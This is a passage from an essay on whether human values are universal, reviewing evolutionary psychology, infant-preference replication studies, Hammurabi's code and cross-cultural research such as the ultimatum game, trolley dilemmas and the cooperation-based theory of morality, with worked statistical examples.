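Tested in this way, Duncker's explanation fits witches and much of the history of lending. It fails for the Hopi, among whom Brandt looked for differences in belief that would explain their values and did not find them. It also fits poorly with the Wari' father who knew exactly what burial involved and still could not bear to think of his child in the ground. A single well-established case of this kind refutes the claim that everyone values the same meaning in the same way, and Brandt's is probably one. It does not refute the weaker claim that many apparent conflicts of value are really differences in belief or circumstance.

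Ragsdale is more hopeful. In *Relational Determination in Interpersonal and Intrapsychic Experience* (2021), he argues that if conflicts of value come from different understandings of a situation, people may be able to understand and reconcile them. The end of the witch trials suggests that some of these conflicts can be reconciled. But a belief about the afterlife can be as hard to change as any value, and people in different circumstances may keep understanding an act differently as long as those circumstances last.

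## The argument that all humans share one mental design, 1990 to 2024

Bastian and Boas believed that people everywhere have the same kind of mind, but neither could explain why it would stay the same. Almost every person has a unique set of genes, and some populations lived apart for thousands of years, so their minds might well have diverged. The anthropologist John Tooby and the psychologist Leda Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, argued that sexual reproduction keeps human minds alike.

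*On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (Tooby and Cosmides, 1990) starts from the idea that the mind contains many complex adaptations. An adaptation is a feature that spread because it helped our ancestors to reproduce, and a complex one, such as the eye, has many parts that only work together. Tooby and Cosmides' main example is sexual jealousy, which they describe as combining a way of spotting signs of infidelity with particular feelings and ways of treating partners and rivals.

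Building something so elaborate takes hundreds or thousands of genes, but each parent passes on only a random half of his or her genes. If the genes for a complex organ differed from person to person, hardly anyone would inherit all of them, and those who did would not pass the whole set on to their children. A partial set builds an organ that works badly or not at all. So the genes can work together reliably only if practically everyone has them.

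If an organ needs *n* genes, each inherited independently and carried by a share *p* of the population, then the share of people with all of them is *pⁿ*.

| Genes needed | Share of people carrying each gene | Share of people with all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50% | about 0.1% |
| 10 | 99% | about 90% |
| 100 | 99% | about 37% |
| 100 | 99.9% | about 90% |

Someone who has all ten genes, despite the odds in the first row, is unlikely to pass the full set on to a child. If he has one copy of each and his partner has none, their child has a 1 in 1,024 chance of inheriting all ten.

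The calculation gives a very different result when a trait doesn't need every gene. Suppose ten genes each make a person slightly quicker to anger, and half the population carries each one. Only one person in a thousand has all ten, as before, but about two thirds of people have four, five or six, and everyone can still get angry. A trait like this can vary as smoothly as height. Tooby and Cosmides accept this. They compare the mind to the stomach, which everyone has, although stomachs vary in size, shape and acidity, and they expect some people to inherit a "shorter fuse" than others.

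Tooby and Cosmides also had to explain why people's genes differ at all if selection favours a uniform design. They argue that the differences protect against disease. Parasites breed much faster than people and adapt to the proteins of the body they live in, so a child whose proteins differ from its parents' is harder to infect. Tooby and Cosmides compare people to three houses with the same floor plan, built of wood, brick and stone. The people living in the houses would notice little difference, but termites from the wooden house could not eat the other two.

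Men and women are an exception, since they have different organs. However, both sexes carry nearly all the genetic instructions for both sets of organs, and a gene on the Y chromosome acts as a switch between them. In other species, the switch is in the environment. A female ant, for example, becomes a queen or a worker depending on what she eats as a larva, and queens and workers can look and behave like different species.

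### Yudkowsky's version and Donald Brown's list

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky brought the argument to a wider audience. In *The Psychological Unity of Humankind*, Yudkowsky (2008) imagines an adaptation that needs six genes, each at a frequency of 10 percent. The chance of getting all six is one in a million. He concludes that there can be no real X-Men, the comic-book mutants born with elaborate powers others lack, and that Einstein's brain had almost the same design as anyone else's. He writes that people "must all be very nearly clones". His larger purpose was to warn readers against expecting nonhuman minds to have human emotions.

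Yudkowsky also argues that when a complex adaptation evolves, if gene B is useful only to people who have gene A, selection won't favour B much until A is nearly universal. One reader correctly objected that B can spread even if only 20 percent of people have A, as long as it doesn't harm the rest. If B gives people with A a 5 percent advantage, its average advantage is 1 percent, which is enough for it to spread slowly. As B becomes common, A becomes more useful and spreads too. Both genes still end up nearly universal, so Yudkowsky's conclusion holds, although his account of the process needs correcting.

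Yudkowsky supports this conclusion by citing a long list of human universals that the anthropologist Donald Brown published in 1991. The list includes storytelling, promises, jealousy, mourning, empathy, a distinction between right and wrong, rules against murder, and favouritism towards one's own group. According to Yudkowsky, these are so common that an anthropologist would hardly bother to report finding them in a newly contacted people.

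Donald Brown compiled the list mainly from ethnographers' accounts of behaviour and language, and from earlier lists, including one by George Murdock. He did not test each item against every society on record. An ethnographer who expects to find something everywhere may also report it on weak evidence, or not notice that it is missing.

Many items are universal partly because he described them so generally. The Greeks, the Callatiae and the Wari' all mourned their dead, though each found another people's way of mourning unbearable. Every society forbids murder, but "murder" means wrongful killing, and the chief's warriors in Benedict's story did not think it was wrong to kill the sleepers. The anthropologist Clifford Geertz had complained in the 1960s that supposed universals such as religion and marriage have little content once they are broad enough to fit every society.

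Even a detailed human universal need not be inborn. Donald Brown allowed that some universals, such as the use of fire, may be ancient inventions that spread with our species, and that others may be responses to facts everyone faces, such as death.

Yudkowsky's other evidence is that people in every known culture show joy, sadness, fear, disgust, anger and surprise with the same facial expressions. That was the standard view in 2008, but researchers have since questioned it. In a study published in 2016, Carlos Crivelli and colleagues showed photographs of faces to people in the Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea. Many of them saw a threat in the wide-eyed, gasping face that Westerners read as fear. The islanders surely feel fear, so the finding concerns how people express and read the emotion, not whether they have it.

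### From shared machinery to shared values

Even if Tooby and Cosmides are right that everyone has the same complex mental adaptations, people could still want very different things, just as ants with the same genes can become queens or workers. They think the human mind also has universal mechanisms that respond to circumstances. With the same mechanism for jealousy, a woman who knows that her husband is having an affair may be jealous for years while her neighbour never feels jealous, and a man who is less attractive than his wife may become jealous on weaker evidence.

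Experience can do more than turn a mechanism on or off. Tooby and Cosmides argue that all learning depends on inborn procedures, because something has to determine which features of the world an animal notices and what it does with them. Dung flies are attracted to a smell that disgusts us because their nervous systems differ from ours. Even so, a universal tendency to adopt one's parents' customs would lead Greek children to burn the dead and Callatian children to eat them.

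The genetic argument also doesn't establish which complex adaptations exist. It shows that if a sense of fairness is a complex adaptation, nearly everyone has it. If people instead learn to be fair, using general abilities such as memory and imitation, only those general abilities have to be universal. Anyone who claims that a particular value is inborn needs evidence about that value.

### What a few genes can change

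In *The 10,000 Year Explosion* (2009), Gregory Cochran, a physicist who had turned to human evolution, and the anthropologist Henry Harpending attacked the idea of psychological unity. They agreed that people have not had time to evolve new complex adaptations since our species left Africa. But they argued that small genetic changes can spread quickly and have large effects, and have probably given different populations slightly different minds.

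Dogs are their best example. Unlike male wolves, male dogs generally do not help raise their pups, although Cochran and Harpending date domestication to only about 15,000 years ago. In Russia, breeders took about forty years to turn wild foxes into animals that enjoy human company. Neither change required new mental organs. Breeding seems to have strengthened or weakened dispositions that the animals' ancestors already had.

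This matters more for values than for anatomy. A population whose members cared half as much about their children would have the same mental machinery as any other, but it would live by very different values. Tooby and Cosmides had conceded the main point nineteen years before the book appeared, when they accepted that selection might have produced differences of degree between populations. They thought it unlikely, for example, that the best threshold for anger is exactly the same everywhere.

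They also reported that about 85 percent of human genetic variation lies within local groups, and only about 7 percent between the groups people call races. Cochran and Harpending replied that about 70 percent of the genetic variation in dogs lies within breeds, yet Great Danes and Chihuahuas are very different. Many small genetic differences add up if they all affect a trait in the same direction. The 85 percent figure therefore doesn't rule out average differences between human groups, but the comparison with dogs doesn't show that there are any, because breeders mated dogs selectively to make the breeds differ, and nobody has done this to human populations.

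The clearest human case is milk digestion. Most mammals lose the ability to digest lactose, the sugar in milk, after weaning, but some human populations that kept cattle acquired a mutation that preserves it. Researchers call this gene–culture coevolution because a custom changed which genes were useful. Cochran and Harpending report that nobody in central or northern Europe had the mutation 7,000 to 8,000 years ago, about a quarter of central Europeans had it 3,000 years ago, and about 80 percent of people in central and northern Europe have it now.

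We can estimate how large an advantage this took. In 3,000 years the odds of having the mutation rose from 1 in 3 against to 4 to 1 in favour, or about twelvefold. If a generation lasts 28 years, that is about 107 generations:

1/3 × (1.0235)¹⁰⁷ ≈ 4

An advantage of between 2 and 3 percent per generation was therefore enough for the mutation to spread. The advantage may have been smaller, since migrating herders probably brought the mutation to some places. The mutation also affected something close to a value. Many adults without it get cramps from milk, while those with it can enjoy milk, so one small genetic difference determines whether a common food is an innate incentive or a source of pain.

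Cochran and Harpending also suggest that farming societies bred obedience into their people, because rulers killed those who resisted them. This would be a genetic difference in values, but they identified no gene for it. Rulers also had more children than their subjects and presumably did not gain power by being submissive, so their descendants may have offset this selection for obedience. People descended from many generations of farmers have also rebelled, including the peasants who revolted after the Black Death and most of the rebels of Saint-Domingue.

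Other claims in the book have not held up well. It gives a variant of a gene involved in brain growth as one example of recent mental evolution, but researchers found no difference in brain size between people with and without the variant.

The same arithmetic supports Huemer's point that biological evolution is too slow to explain the end of slavery. About four generations passed between Clarkson's first campaign and the abolition of slavery in Brazil. In that time, a gene as advantageous as the one for digesting milk would have spread from 50 percent of the population to only about 52 percent. Genetic differences may still have some influence on how strongly people feel.

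Gene–culture coevolution can also make people more alike. Peter Richerson and Robert Boyd have argued that for tens of thousands of years all human groups had rules and punished those who broke them, which favoured people who learned rules easily and felt shame at breaking them. This pressure would have existed everywhere, whereas dairying was confined to some regions. If Richerson and Boyd are right, culture helped to give all humans the same readiness to adopt values, but the values they adopt depend on their group.

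### Do babies prefer helpers?

An inborn value should appear in children before anyone has had much time to teach it. In 2007 the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom reported apparent evidence of such a value in infants who could not yet speak. The infants watched a wooden shape with large eyes, the Climber, try and fail to get up a steep hill. In some scenes another shape, the Helper, pushed it up from below, and in others a third shape, the Hinderer, pushed it back down. The researchers repeated the scenes until the infants lost interest, then offered them the Helper and the Hinderer and recorded which one they reached for.

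Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds reached for the Helper. If infants chose at random, at least 26 of 28 would pick the Helper less than twice in a million experiments. Luck is therefore a very poor explanation for the original result, though something other than a liking for helpfulness could have caused it.

Another group of psychologists soon suggested that infants might have liked whichever character they associated with the Climber's bouncing up and down when it reached the top. To test this, Hamlin (2015) compared the effect of the bouncing with that of a social cue, whether the Climber gazed towards its goal, in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants*. She concluded that the gaze produced the preference. Infants apparently favoured the Helper only when the Climber's gaze showed them what it was trying to do.

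Other laboratories had trouble reproducing the effect. Hamlin and Wynn had also run a puppet show in which one character helped another to open a box and a third slammed it shut, and 75 percent of nine-month-olds chose the helper. *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers* (Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues, 2015) reports two failed attempts to reproduce this result, the first of which followed the original method as closely as possible. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020) ran a version of the hill experiment with animated videos and detailed advice from Hamlin, described in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* Exactly half of the infants, 16 out of 32, reached for the helper.

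The largest test came from ManyBabies, a network of laboratories that run the same infant experiment together. Kelsey Lucca and colleagues, including Hamlin, published the results in 2024 as *Infants' social evaluation of helpers and hinderers*. They registered their plan in advance and tested 1,018 infants at 37 laboratories on five continents. The analysis included 567 of them, aged five and a half to ten and a half months. Some saw the hill scenes, and a comparison group saw the same movements with a lifeless object in place of the Climber.

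| Study | Age | Infants who chose the helper |
|---|---|---|
| Hamlin, Wynn and Bloom, 2007 | 6 and 10 months | 26 of 28 (93%) |
| Schlingloff and colleagues, 2020 | 14 to 16 months | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| ManyBabies, 2024 | 5.5 to 10.5 months | 49.34% |

In the comparison group, about 56 percent chose the character that had pushed the object up, which was also not reliably different from chance. Roughly 300 infants saw the scenes with the Climber. In a group that size, a result so close to half is compatible with a true preference of up to about 55 percent, but not with one near 93 percent.

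Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) have since reported a more favourable result in *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*. They showed recorded puppet shows to infants at home over Zoom. A puppet dropped its ball, and another puppet either returned it or took it away. The researchers measured where the infants looked instead of what they reached for, and the infants looked more at the helper. Woo and colleagues add that the overall preference for helpful characters remains when researchers pool all the published studies, including the failures.

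I give the ManyBabies result more weight than the pooled estimate, because studies that find nothing are less likely to be published. Looking at a helper is also weaker evidence of approval than reaching for one, since people look at things for many reasons. In Woo and colleagues' other experiments, each inconsistent character acted one way four times and the opposite way once. When the opposite act came last, only one of the planned analyses showed a preference, and when it came first, none did. Real people are rarely as consistent as the puppets, so a preference this fragile would not help an infant much in judging people.

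An inborn preference for helpers may still exist. It may be weak, show only when infants watch live puppets, or develop later, since inborn traits can appear long after birth, as beards do. But the later a preference appears, the harder it is to rule out learning. By eleven months, an infant has spent most of its waking life with people who feed it and pick it up when it cries, and it could have learned from them that helpful people are good to be near.

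Even if the original result were right, it would not show whose welfare infants care about. In 2013 Hamlin, Wynn and two colleagues let infants choose between two foods, then showed them puppets that liked either the same food or the other one. Infants of nine and fourteen months preferred characters who were kind to the puppet that shared their taste and characters who were mean to the puppet that didn't. The study used methods similar to those behind the result that failed to replicate, so its finding may not hold up either. If it does, infants' preferences are closer to the favouritism on Donald Brown's list than to an impartial concern for others.

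### Rights, the nervous system and Hammurabi

In *Dignity neuroscience* (2021), Tara White and Meghan Gonsalves try to ground human rights in the brain. They propose that people everywhere need freedom from want, freedom from fear and some control over their own lives, because human brains develop and work badly without them. They add that each person's brain is unique and that rights should belong to everyone unconditionally. In their view, the nervous system that all people share explains why declarations of rights have resembled one another for thousands of years, from the Babylonian king Hammurabi's law code onwards.

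Most of the resemblance among modern declarations comes from borrowing. Thomas Jefferson advised Lafayette on his draft of the French declaration of 1789, and the first draft of the Universal Declaration of 1948 drew on dozens of existing constitutions. Hammurabi's code, from about 1750 BC, is a better test because it is much older.

In the prologue to his law code, Hammurabi says the gods chose him to keep the strong from oppressing the weak. Yet the code's penalty for putting out a person's eye depended on the victim's social rank.

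| Person who lost the eye | What the attacker had to give |
|---|---|
| A free man of the upper class | his own eye |
| A commoner | a mina of silver, about half a kilogram |
| A slave | half the slave's price |

Under Hammurabi's laws, anyone who hid a runaway slave could be put to death, and a master could cut off the ear of a slave who denied belonging to him. But a man who handed over his wife or children to work off a debt got them back after three years. Hammurabi recognised that bondage is a misfortune, and he limited it for the families of free debtors but not for people who were already slaves.

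White and Gonsalves can explain part of this. Babylonians valued their eyes, their families and their freedom, as people do now. Any list of protections will probably mention them because human bodies and needs are so similar. But losing an eye hurts a slave as much as it hurts his master. If a shared nervous system were enough to produce equal rights, the code would have set one penalty for blinding someone instead of three. The code lacks the right that White and Gonsalves call unconditional.

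A Babylonian master did not have to doubt that his slave felt pain as he did, and he relied on that similarity when he threatened to cut off the slave's ear.

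## Measuring moral agreement across societies, 2001 to 2025

A law code records what a ruler was willing to enforce, and many of Hammurabi's subjects may have disagreed with his laws. Researchers can learn more about ordinary people's values by asking people in many societies the same question, or by searching written descriptions of many societies for the same rule. Since 2001 they have done both on a large scale.

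### Dividing money in fifteen societies

The anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues ran an economic experiment called the ultimatum game in fifteen small-scale societies and published the first results as *In Search of Homo Economicus* (2001). One player receives a sum of money, often worth a day's wages or more, and offers part of it to a second player. If the second player accepts, both keep their shares. Otherwise, neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money, the second would accept any offer above zero, so the first would offer almost nothing.

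The average offer ranged from 26 percent among the Machiguenga, who farm and forage in the Peruvian Amazon, to 58 percent among the whale hunters of Lamalera in Indonesia. Students in industrial countries usually offer a little over 40 percent. Machiguenga responders accepted nearly every offer, however low, while Au and Gnau responders in Papua New Guinea often refused offers of more than half.

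Two features of a society predicted its average offer: how much people relied on cooperation outside the family to make a living, and how much they bought and sold in markets. Together these explained about two thirds of the variation between societies, although fifteen societies are too few for a precise estimate. Age, sex and wealth did not consistently predict what individuals offered. The fuller 2005 report, *"Economic Man" in Cross-Cultural Perspective*, reached the same general conclusion.

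The offers measure a mixture of values and situational meaning, so they don't show that the whalers value fairness twice as much as the Machiguenga. In the New Guinea societies, accepting a large gift puts a person in the giver's debt, which is a good reason to refuse one. The Orma, herders in Kenya, played a related game about contributing to a common fund and immediately recognised it as *harambee*, the collection that Kenyan villagers hold to build a school or a road. The researchers could give every player the same rules, but each society had its own idea of what kind of occasion the game was, as Duncker would have expected.

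### Distance, intention and the runaway trolley

Researchers can describe an act more fully in a story than in a game. For *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies* (2015), Fessler, Barrett and colleagues read seven stories to 237 adults in five small-scale societies, a Ukrainian village and two Californian cities. In one story a man batters his wife without provocation, and in others a man steals a stranger's money, cheats a stranger in the market or rapes a woman he doesn't know. On average, 95 percent of participants judged the act bad or extremely bad, so the societies agreed far more closely about these acts than about how to divide money.

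The researchers then asked how bad the same act would be if a local authority had said it was "not bad", if it had happened long ago, or if it had happened far away in another society. In all seven societies, people judged it less harshly if it was distant in time or place. In four of them, people also judged it clearly less harshly if an authority had approved it. Fessler and colleagues call this moral parochialism. They explain it by arguing that people benefit from condemning wrongdoers, for example by gaining a good reputation and protection from being the next victim, but mostly when the wrongdoers are nearby.

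Two other psychologists, Jared Piazza and Paulo Sousa, pointed out that most participants had not changed their answers. Fessler, Holbrook and colleagues replied in *Moral parochialism misunderstood* (2016) that participants who became more lenient outnumbered those who became harsher by more than four to one when an authority approved, nine to one for acts long ago and eleven to one for acts far away. *Folk Moral Objectivism* supports the critics on one point, since it found that people usually treat clearly unjust harm as wrong in other places too. The two findings are compatible, because people seem to apply their rules everywhere but care somewhat less about breaches that are far away.

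Britons petitioned against a slave trade that was an ocean away, so a judgement weakened by distance can still be strong enough to act on when acting requires little sacrifice. A slave who cooked his master's dinner was as near to him as anyone, so the study's findings about distance do not show how a slaveholder judged harm to his own slaves. Its stories varied where and when the act happened, but never the victim's rank.

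In 2016 H. Clark Barrett and many of the same researchers published *Small-Scale Societies Exhibit Fundamental Variation in the Role of Intentions in Moral Judgment*. They asked 322 people in ten societies to judge harmful acts, such as theft and poisoning a water supply, committed either deliberately or by accident. Intention mattered most in Los Angeles and the Ukrainian village. It mattered much less in some of the small-scale societies, and hardly at all on Yasawa, an island in Fiji. The Hadza of Tanzania and the Himba of Namibia judged poisoning the water to be as bad as possible whether it was deliberate or accidental. But people in nearly every society accepted self-defence and necessity as excuses.

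These results are a problem for Duncker, because every listener heard whether the act was deliberate. His defenders could answer that carelessly poisoning the only well in a dry country means something different from spilling chemicals in a city with other water sources. This could explain the Hadza and Himba answers, but it works less well for Yasawa, where intention also made little difference to how people judged other acts.

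The largest of these experiments concerned a dilemma in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people and someone can save them by sacrificing one. One person dies and five live in every version, but American experiments had shown that people object more if the rescuer pushes the victim into the trolley's path than if he pulls a switch that drops the victim through a trapdoor. They object to pushing most when the rescuer uses the victim's body to stop the trolley, rather than killing him as a side effect. Bence Bago and a large team repeated the experiments with 27,502 participants in 45 countries and published the results in 2022 as *Situational Factors Shape Moral Judgements in the Trolley Dilemma*.

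Participants in all three groups of countries, which the researchers called Western, Eastern and Southern, found the sacrifice less acceptable when it involved pushing the victim. Outside the West, the researchers could not establish whether using the victim's body made pushing even less acceptable, because the result depended on which participants they excluded. A country's individualism or collectivism had no strong connection with people's judgements.

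The effect of pushing is better evidence of a shared psychology than the Golden Rule is. Missionaries and parents teach the Golden Rule, but hardly anyone teaches children that killing with a switch is less bad than killing by hand, so societies are unlikely to have borrowed this judgment from one another. However, the participants in the trolley study were mostly people whom a university laboratory could recruit. Few were like the Maya villagers whom Hauser and Abarbanell studied, who did not make another supposedly universal distinction, between causing harm and allowing it.

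### Seven kinds of cooperation

Oliver Scott Curry, who works on anthropology and evolution at Oxford, has made the strongest recent claim for moral agreement. He said in a World Economic Forum article (2019) that "everyone everywhere shares a common moral code". His evidence comes from *Is It Good to Cooperate?* (Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse, 2019), which tests the theory that morality is a collection of solutions to problems of cooperation.

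The theory starts from situations in which everyone can do better by working together, or at least by avoiding a fight. Game theorists call these non-zero-sum games, because one person's gain need not be another's loss. Curry and colleagues identify seven kinds of behaviour that achieve these shared gains, and predict that people everywhere will regard each as morally good.

| Problem | Behaviour that helps to solve it |
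|---|---|
| Relatives share genes and can gain by helping one another | helping kin |
| People must coordinate to hunt, build or defend themselves | helping the group |
| A partner may take a favour and give nothing back | returning favours, and avenging injuries |
| Rivals can hurt each other badly in a fight | showing bravery, so that the weaker backs down |
| The loser of a contest may keep challenging the winner | deferring to superiors |
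| Several people want something they can split | dividing it |
| Several people want something one of them already has | respecting possession |

To test the prediction, they used the Human Relations Area Files, an archive of ethnographies that specialists have indexed paragraph by paragraph. They chose a standard sample of 60 societies from six regions. The archive holds at least 1,200 pages on each society, and at least one trained ethnographer had lived there for more than a year and knew the language. They collected paragraphs indexed under ethics or norms and added others found by keyword search, for a total of 3,460 paragraphs from 603 sources.

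Curry and Mullins each read every paragraph and recorded whether it presented any of the seven behaviours as morally good or bad. They kept 1,426 paragraphs that seemed relevant, and a third reader who did not know the hypothesis coded those again. The readers then discussed their disagreements until they had resolved them all. They found 962 moral judgements of the seven behaviours in 761 paragraphs, and all but one were favourable.

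The exception came from Chuuk, a group of islands in Micronesia, where one ethnographer reported that people admired a man who stole openly because it showed he feared no one. Seven other paragraphs record that the Chuuk approved of respecting property. Curry and colleagues interpret the exception as one kind of cooperation overriding another, since fearlessness is also a trait they expect people to admire.

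The average society had evidence for between four and five of the seven behaviours. Societies with more paragraphs in the archive tended to have evidence for more of the behaviours, so many of the gaps probably reflect what ethnographers happened to write down. None of the 60 societies regarded any of the seven behaviours as bad overall, and the approved behaviours appeared about equally often in every region. This is strong evidence against Locke's claim that nearly every moral rule is condemned by some society, at least for rules as general as these.

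The coding was least reliable for fairness. Kappa, which measures how often two readers agree beyond chance, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.75 for property but only 0.14 for dividing disputed resources, because the third reader had counted every kind of sharing. After the readers settled on a stricter definition, they found fairness in just nine societies. Even if those nine were independent of one another, about 28 percent of all societies could disapprove of such division and a sample of nine would still include none of them one time in twenty.

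The moral judgements built into English words also bias the result towards the prediction. Readers were told to count the mere mention of "family loyalty" or "property rights" as approval. "Theft" means taking what one should not take, and "cowardice" is a reproach, so an ethnographer who uses these words has already condemned the behaviour. "Murder" on Donald Brown's list of universals has the same problem. This makes 961 out of 962 less surprising, though it can't account for the whole result, since many ethnographers describe the approval at length.

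### Cooperation with whom?

The sample includes the Akan of West Africa and the Hausa, who live mainly in what is now northern Nigeria. Each approved of six of the seven behaviours. Both also held slaves, as did at least a third of the societies in Murdock's larger sample. This does not conflict with Curry and colleagues' findings, because they coded whether people approve of a kind of cooperation, not whom the rule protects.

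A slave society can value everything in the table. A man who joins a slave raid shows bravery and loyalty to his group, and he provides for his family by leaving the captives to his children. A neighbour who returns a runaway respects property, and a slave who obeys defers to his superiors. The codebook describes the property rule as not stealing "from your group at least". Curry and colleagues mention that societies varied in who could own what, and give people owning "each other" as one example, but they did not code these differences.

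Fairness is not an exception, even though slavery is such an unequal bargain. In the theory, people divide a disputed resource according to their bargaining power, so they get equal shares only if they are equally powerful. A slave has almost no bargaining power, so the theory gives no reason to expect that his master would think he owed the slave much.

The claim that everyone approves of promoting the common good therefore doesn't specify whose good counts. Abolitionists mainly changed whose good counted, so coding Britain in 1750 and in 1850 by this method would probably have shown no change.

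### The replies to critics

*Current Anthropology* printed four comments with the article. The psychologist Paul Bloom asked what could count against the theory, given that some utilitarians deny special duties to relatives and some anarchists reject deference. Curry and colleagues answered that they had looked for such views in 60 societies and found none, so these people are outliers. This is a fair answer about whole societies, but it doesn't explain how the outliers came to their views.

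Bloom also objected that showing people moralise cooperation is not enough, because they may moralise other things too. He argued that people everywhere care about sex and the treatment of the dead, and that those outraged by a man having sex with a pig are not worried that he is a bad cooperator. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* similarly objects that the theory neglects disgust. Curry and colleagues reply that disgust becomes moral only when it helps to solve a problem of cooperation, such as keeping a corpse from infecting the neighbours. They suggest that sexual morality is also about cooperation, since infidelity, for example, breaks an agreement, and bestiality is shameful because it suggests that a man cannot attract a partner.

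The Wari' are a difficult case for this reply. Roasting and eating a corpse disposes of it, as burial does, but the Wari' found eating the dead compassionate and burying them cruel, and a theory about infection doesn't explain why. Curry and colleagues might say that families and in-laws strengthened their ties by performing the funeral together. That may be true, but almost any shared custom strengthens some tie, so they need to specify in advance which customs would not count.

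Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban, also psychologists, argued that moral rules often make everyone worse off or serve the interests of those who endorse them. In one experiment they cited, one player did three times as much work as the other. The player who did more thought it fairer to divide the earnings in proportion to work, while the other thought an equal split was fairer. They also pointed to the trolley dilemma, in which people refuse to kill one person to save several. Curry and colleagues accepted both facts but replied that evolved strategies for cooperation can be expected to serve the people who use them, and to work as simple rules rather than calculations of the best result.

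David Wong accepted that cooperation is a central function of morality but thought that morality also offers ideals of a worthwhile life. He doubted that there is one correct way to resolve conflicts between values, such as when a son must decide whether to report his father for stealing a sheep. Curry and colleagues noticed that some societies seemed to put family before group and others the reverse, but they recorded only whether a value was present, not how much weight it had. Societies that shared all seven values could therefore still disagree about which should take priority when they conflict.

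### Reading 256 societies by machine

Coding paragraphs by hand is slow, so Alfano, Cheong and Curry (2024) automated it in *Moral universals*. They built lists of words for each of the seven behaviours, such as "alliance" for group loyalty and "split the difference" for fairness, and added related terms from a large database of English. They then used a program to calculate what share of the words in each of 9,653 paragraphs on ethics came from each list. The paragraphs covered 256 societies, including the original 60.

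| Behaviour | 60 societies, by hand | The same 60, by machine | All 256, by machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helping kin | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Helping the group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Reciprocity | 72% | 88% | 74% |
| Bravery (the machine also counted generosity) | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Deference | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Fairness | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The machine found fairness in almost four times as many of the original societies as the human readers had, because it wrongly selected many paragraphs. For helping kin, for example, it identified 110 of the 138 paragraphs that readers had coded, but it also selected 469 that they had not, so only about one in five of its selections was correct. Alfano and colleagues acknowledge that the method overestimates how common the values are. They argue that the error is about the same in the new societies as in the old ones, so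 the true figures for the two groups are probably similar too.

The word count also cannot distinguish approval from disapproval. A passage that says helping one's family is good gets the same score as one that says it is bad. The study therefore adds evidence that people in many more societies talk about these subjects, but little evidence that they agree about them.

The most useful part of the paper is the passages that Alfano and colleagues read themselves. The !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting, and their heroes are healers. John Ladd, whose fieldwork Doris and his co-authors discuss, reported that the Navaho saw no moral duty to repay a gift, although another ethnographer reported that they repaid every debt. Several peoples admired certain thefts. The Bedouin were proud of stealing an enemy's cattle and did not count it as robbery. Pashtun adults in northern Pakistan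 encouraged children to steal from other houses.

Alfano and colleagues attribute the apparent counter-examples to competition between the seven values. The Bedouin case looks more like a matter of moral scope, because the Bedouin rule against stealing did not protect their enemies.

### Galton's problem

At a meeting in London in 1888, the anthropologist Edward Tylor presented a comparison of marriage customs in several hundred societies. The statistician Francis Galton asked how many of them were independent cases, since tribes that had taken a custom from the same source would be duplicate copies of one original. Anthropologists still call this Galton's problem. Burial among the Wari', for example, is not an independent case, because they took it from the missionaries.

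A standard formula shows how much information such copying can remove. Suppose *n* societies fall into groups of *m* neighbours or relatives, and the members of each group resemble one another with a correlation *r*, where 0 means no more than strangers do and 1 means they are identical. Then:

effective number of societies = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*)

If 60 societies fall into six groups of ten, with a correlation of 0.5 within each group (an invented figure), they provide as much information as 60 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 11 independent societies. If we find no exception to a rule in 60 independent societies, we can be fairly confident that fewer than 5 percent of all societies are exceptions. With 11, that limit rises to about 24 percent.

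Curry and colleagues used a sample that anthropologists had designed to reduce the problem, but they say the sample does not remove it completely. All eleven societies in its Mediterranean group, which runs from the Highland Scots to the Somali, are mainly Christian or Muslim. Their approval of respecting parents and not stealing may come partly from the same few texts. Expanding the sample from 60 societies to 256 can make the problem worse, because a larger sample includes more close neighbours.

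Societies can resemble each other because they are neighbours or share ancestors, and researchers have three main ways to correct for this. They can choose societies that are far apart in distance and language, as Murdock did for the sample of 186. They can add information on distance and shared ancestry to a statistical model, so that they do not mistake a resemblance between neighbours for the effect of something else. Or they can use family trees of languages to estimate when a custom appeared or disappeared, and count those changes instead of counting societies. If thirty related peoples inherited a rule from one ancestor, researchers using this method count one origin rather than thirty.

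These corrections work best for customs that some societies have and others lack. If every society has a rule against theft within the group, a family tree of societies contains no changes to count, so it can't show whether the rule is inborn or an ancient invention that spread with our species. Funeral customs can change within a generation, so copying alone is unlikely to have preserved such a rule in thousands of separate societies for tens of thousands of years. Human drives or the recurring problems of group life probably support it too.

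Statistical corrections cannot fix flaws in the descriptions themselves. *Gods are watching and so what?*, a study of belief in divine punishment, lists other weaknesses of databases made from ethnographies, including systematically missing information and outdated categories.

### Differences between countries and within them

Questionnaires avoid some of these difficulties, because people answer for themselves. They also reveal how much people in the same country disagree, which a single code for each society conceals. Statisticians measure the spread of answers by their variance, the average squared distance from the mean, and divide it into two parts:

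between-country share = variance between country averages / (variance between country averages + variance within countries)

Suppose three people in each of two countries rate the importance of obedience from 0 to 10 (the numbers are invented). In the first country they answer 2, 4 and 6, which average 4. In the second they answer 3, 5 and 7, which average 5. Within each country the squared distances from the average are 4, 0 and 4, so the variance is 8 / 3 ≈ 2.67. The two country averages each lie 0.5 from the overall average of 4.5, so the variance between them is 0.25. The between-country share of the total variance is 0.25 / (0.25 + 2.67), or about 9 percent. With real samples, researchers also have to allow for small chance differences between the averages.

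In *Whence Differences in Value Priorities?* (2011), Ronald Fischer and Shalom Schwartz calculated this share for three international surveys with well over 100,000 participants in total. The surveys asked how important people considered general values such as independence, helpfulness, wealth and tradition. Country explained little of the variation in most of these values, roughly a tenth on average. People nearly everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, competence and good relationships as highly important. Fischer and Schwartz concluded that only conformity fit the pattern expected if people learned their values from a shared national culture, with agreement inside countries and differences between them.

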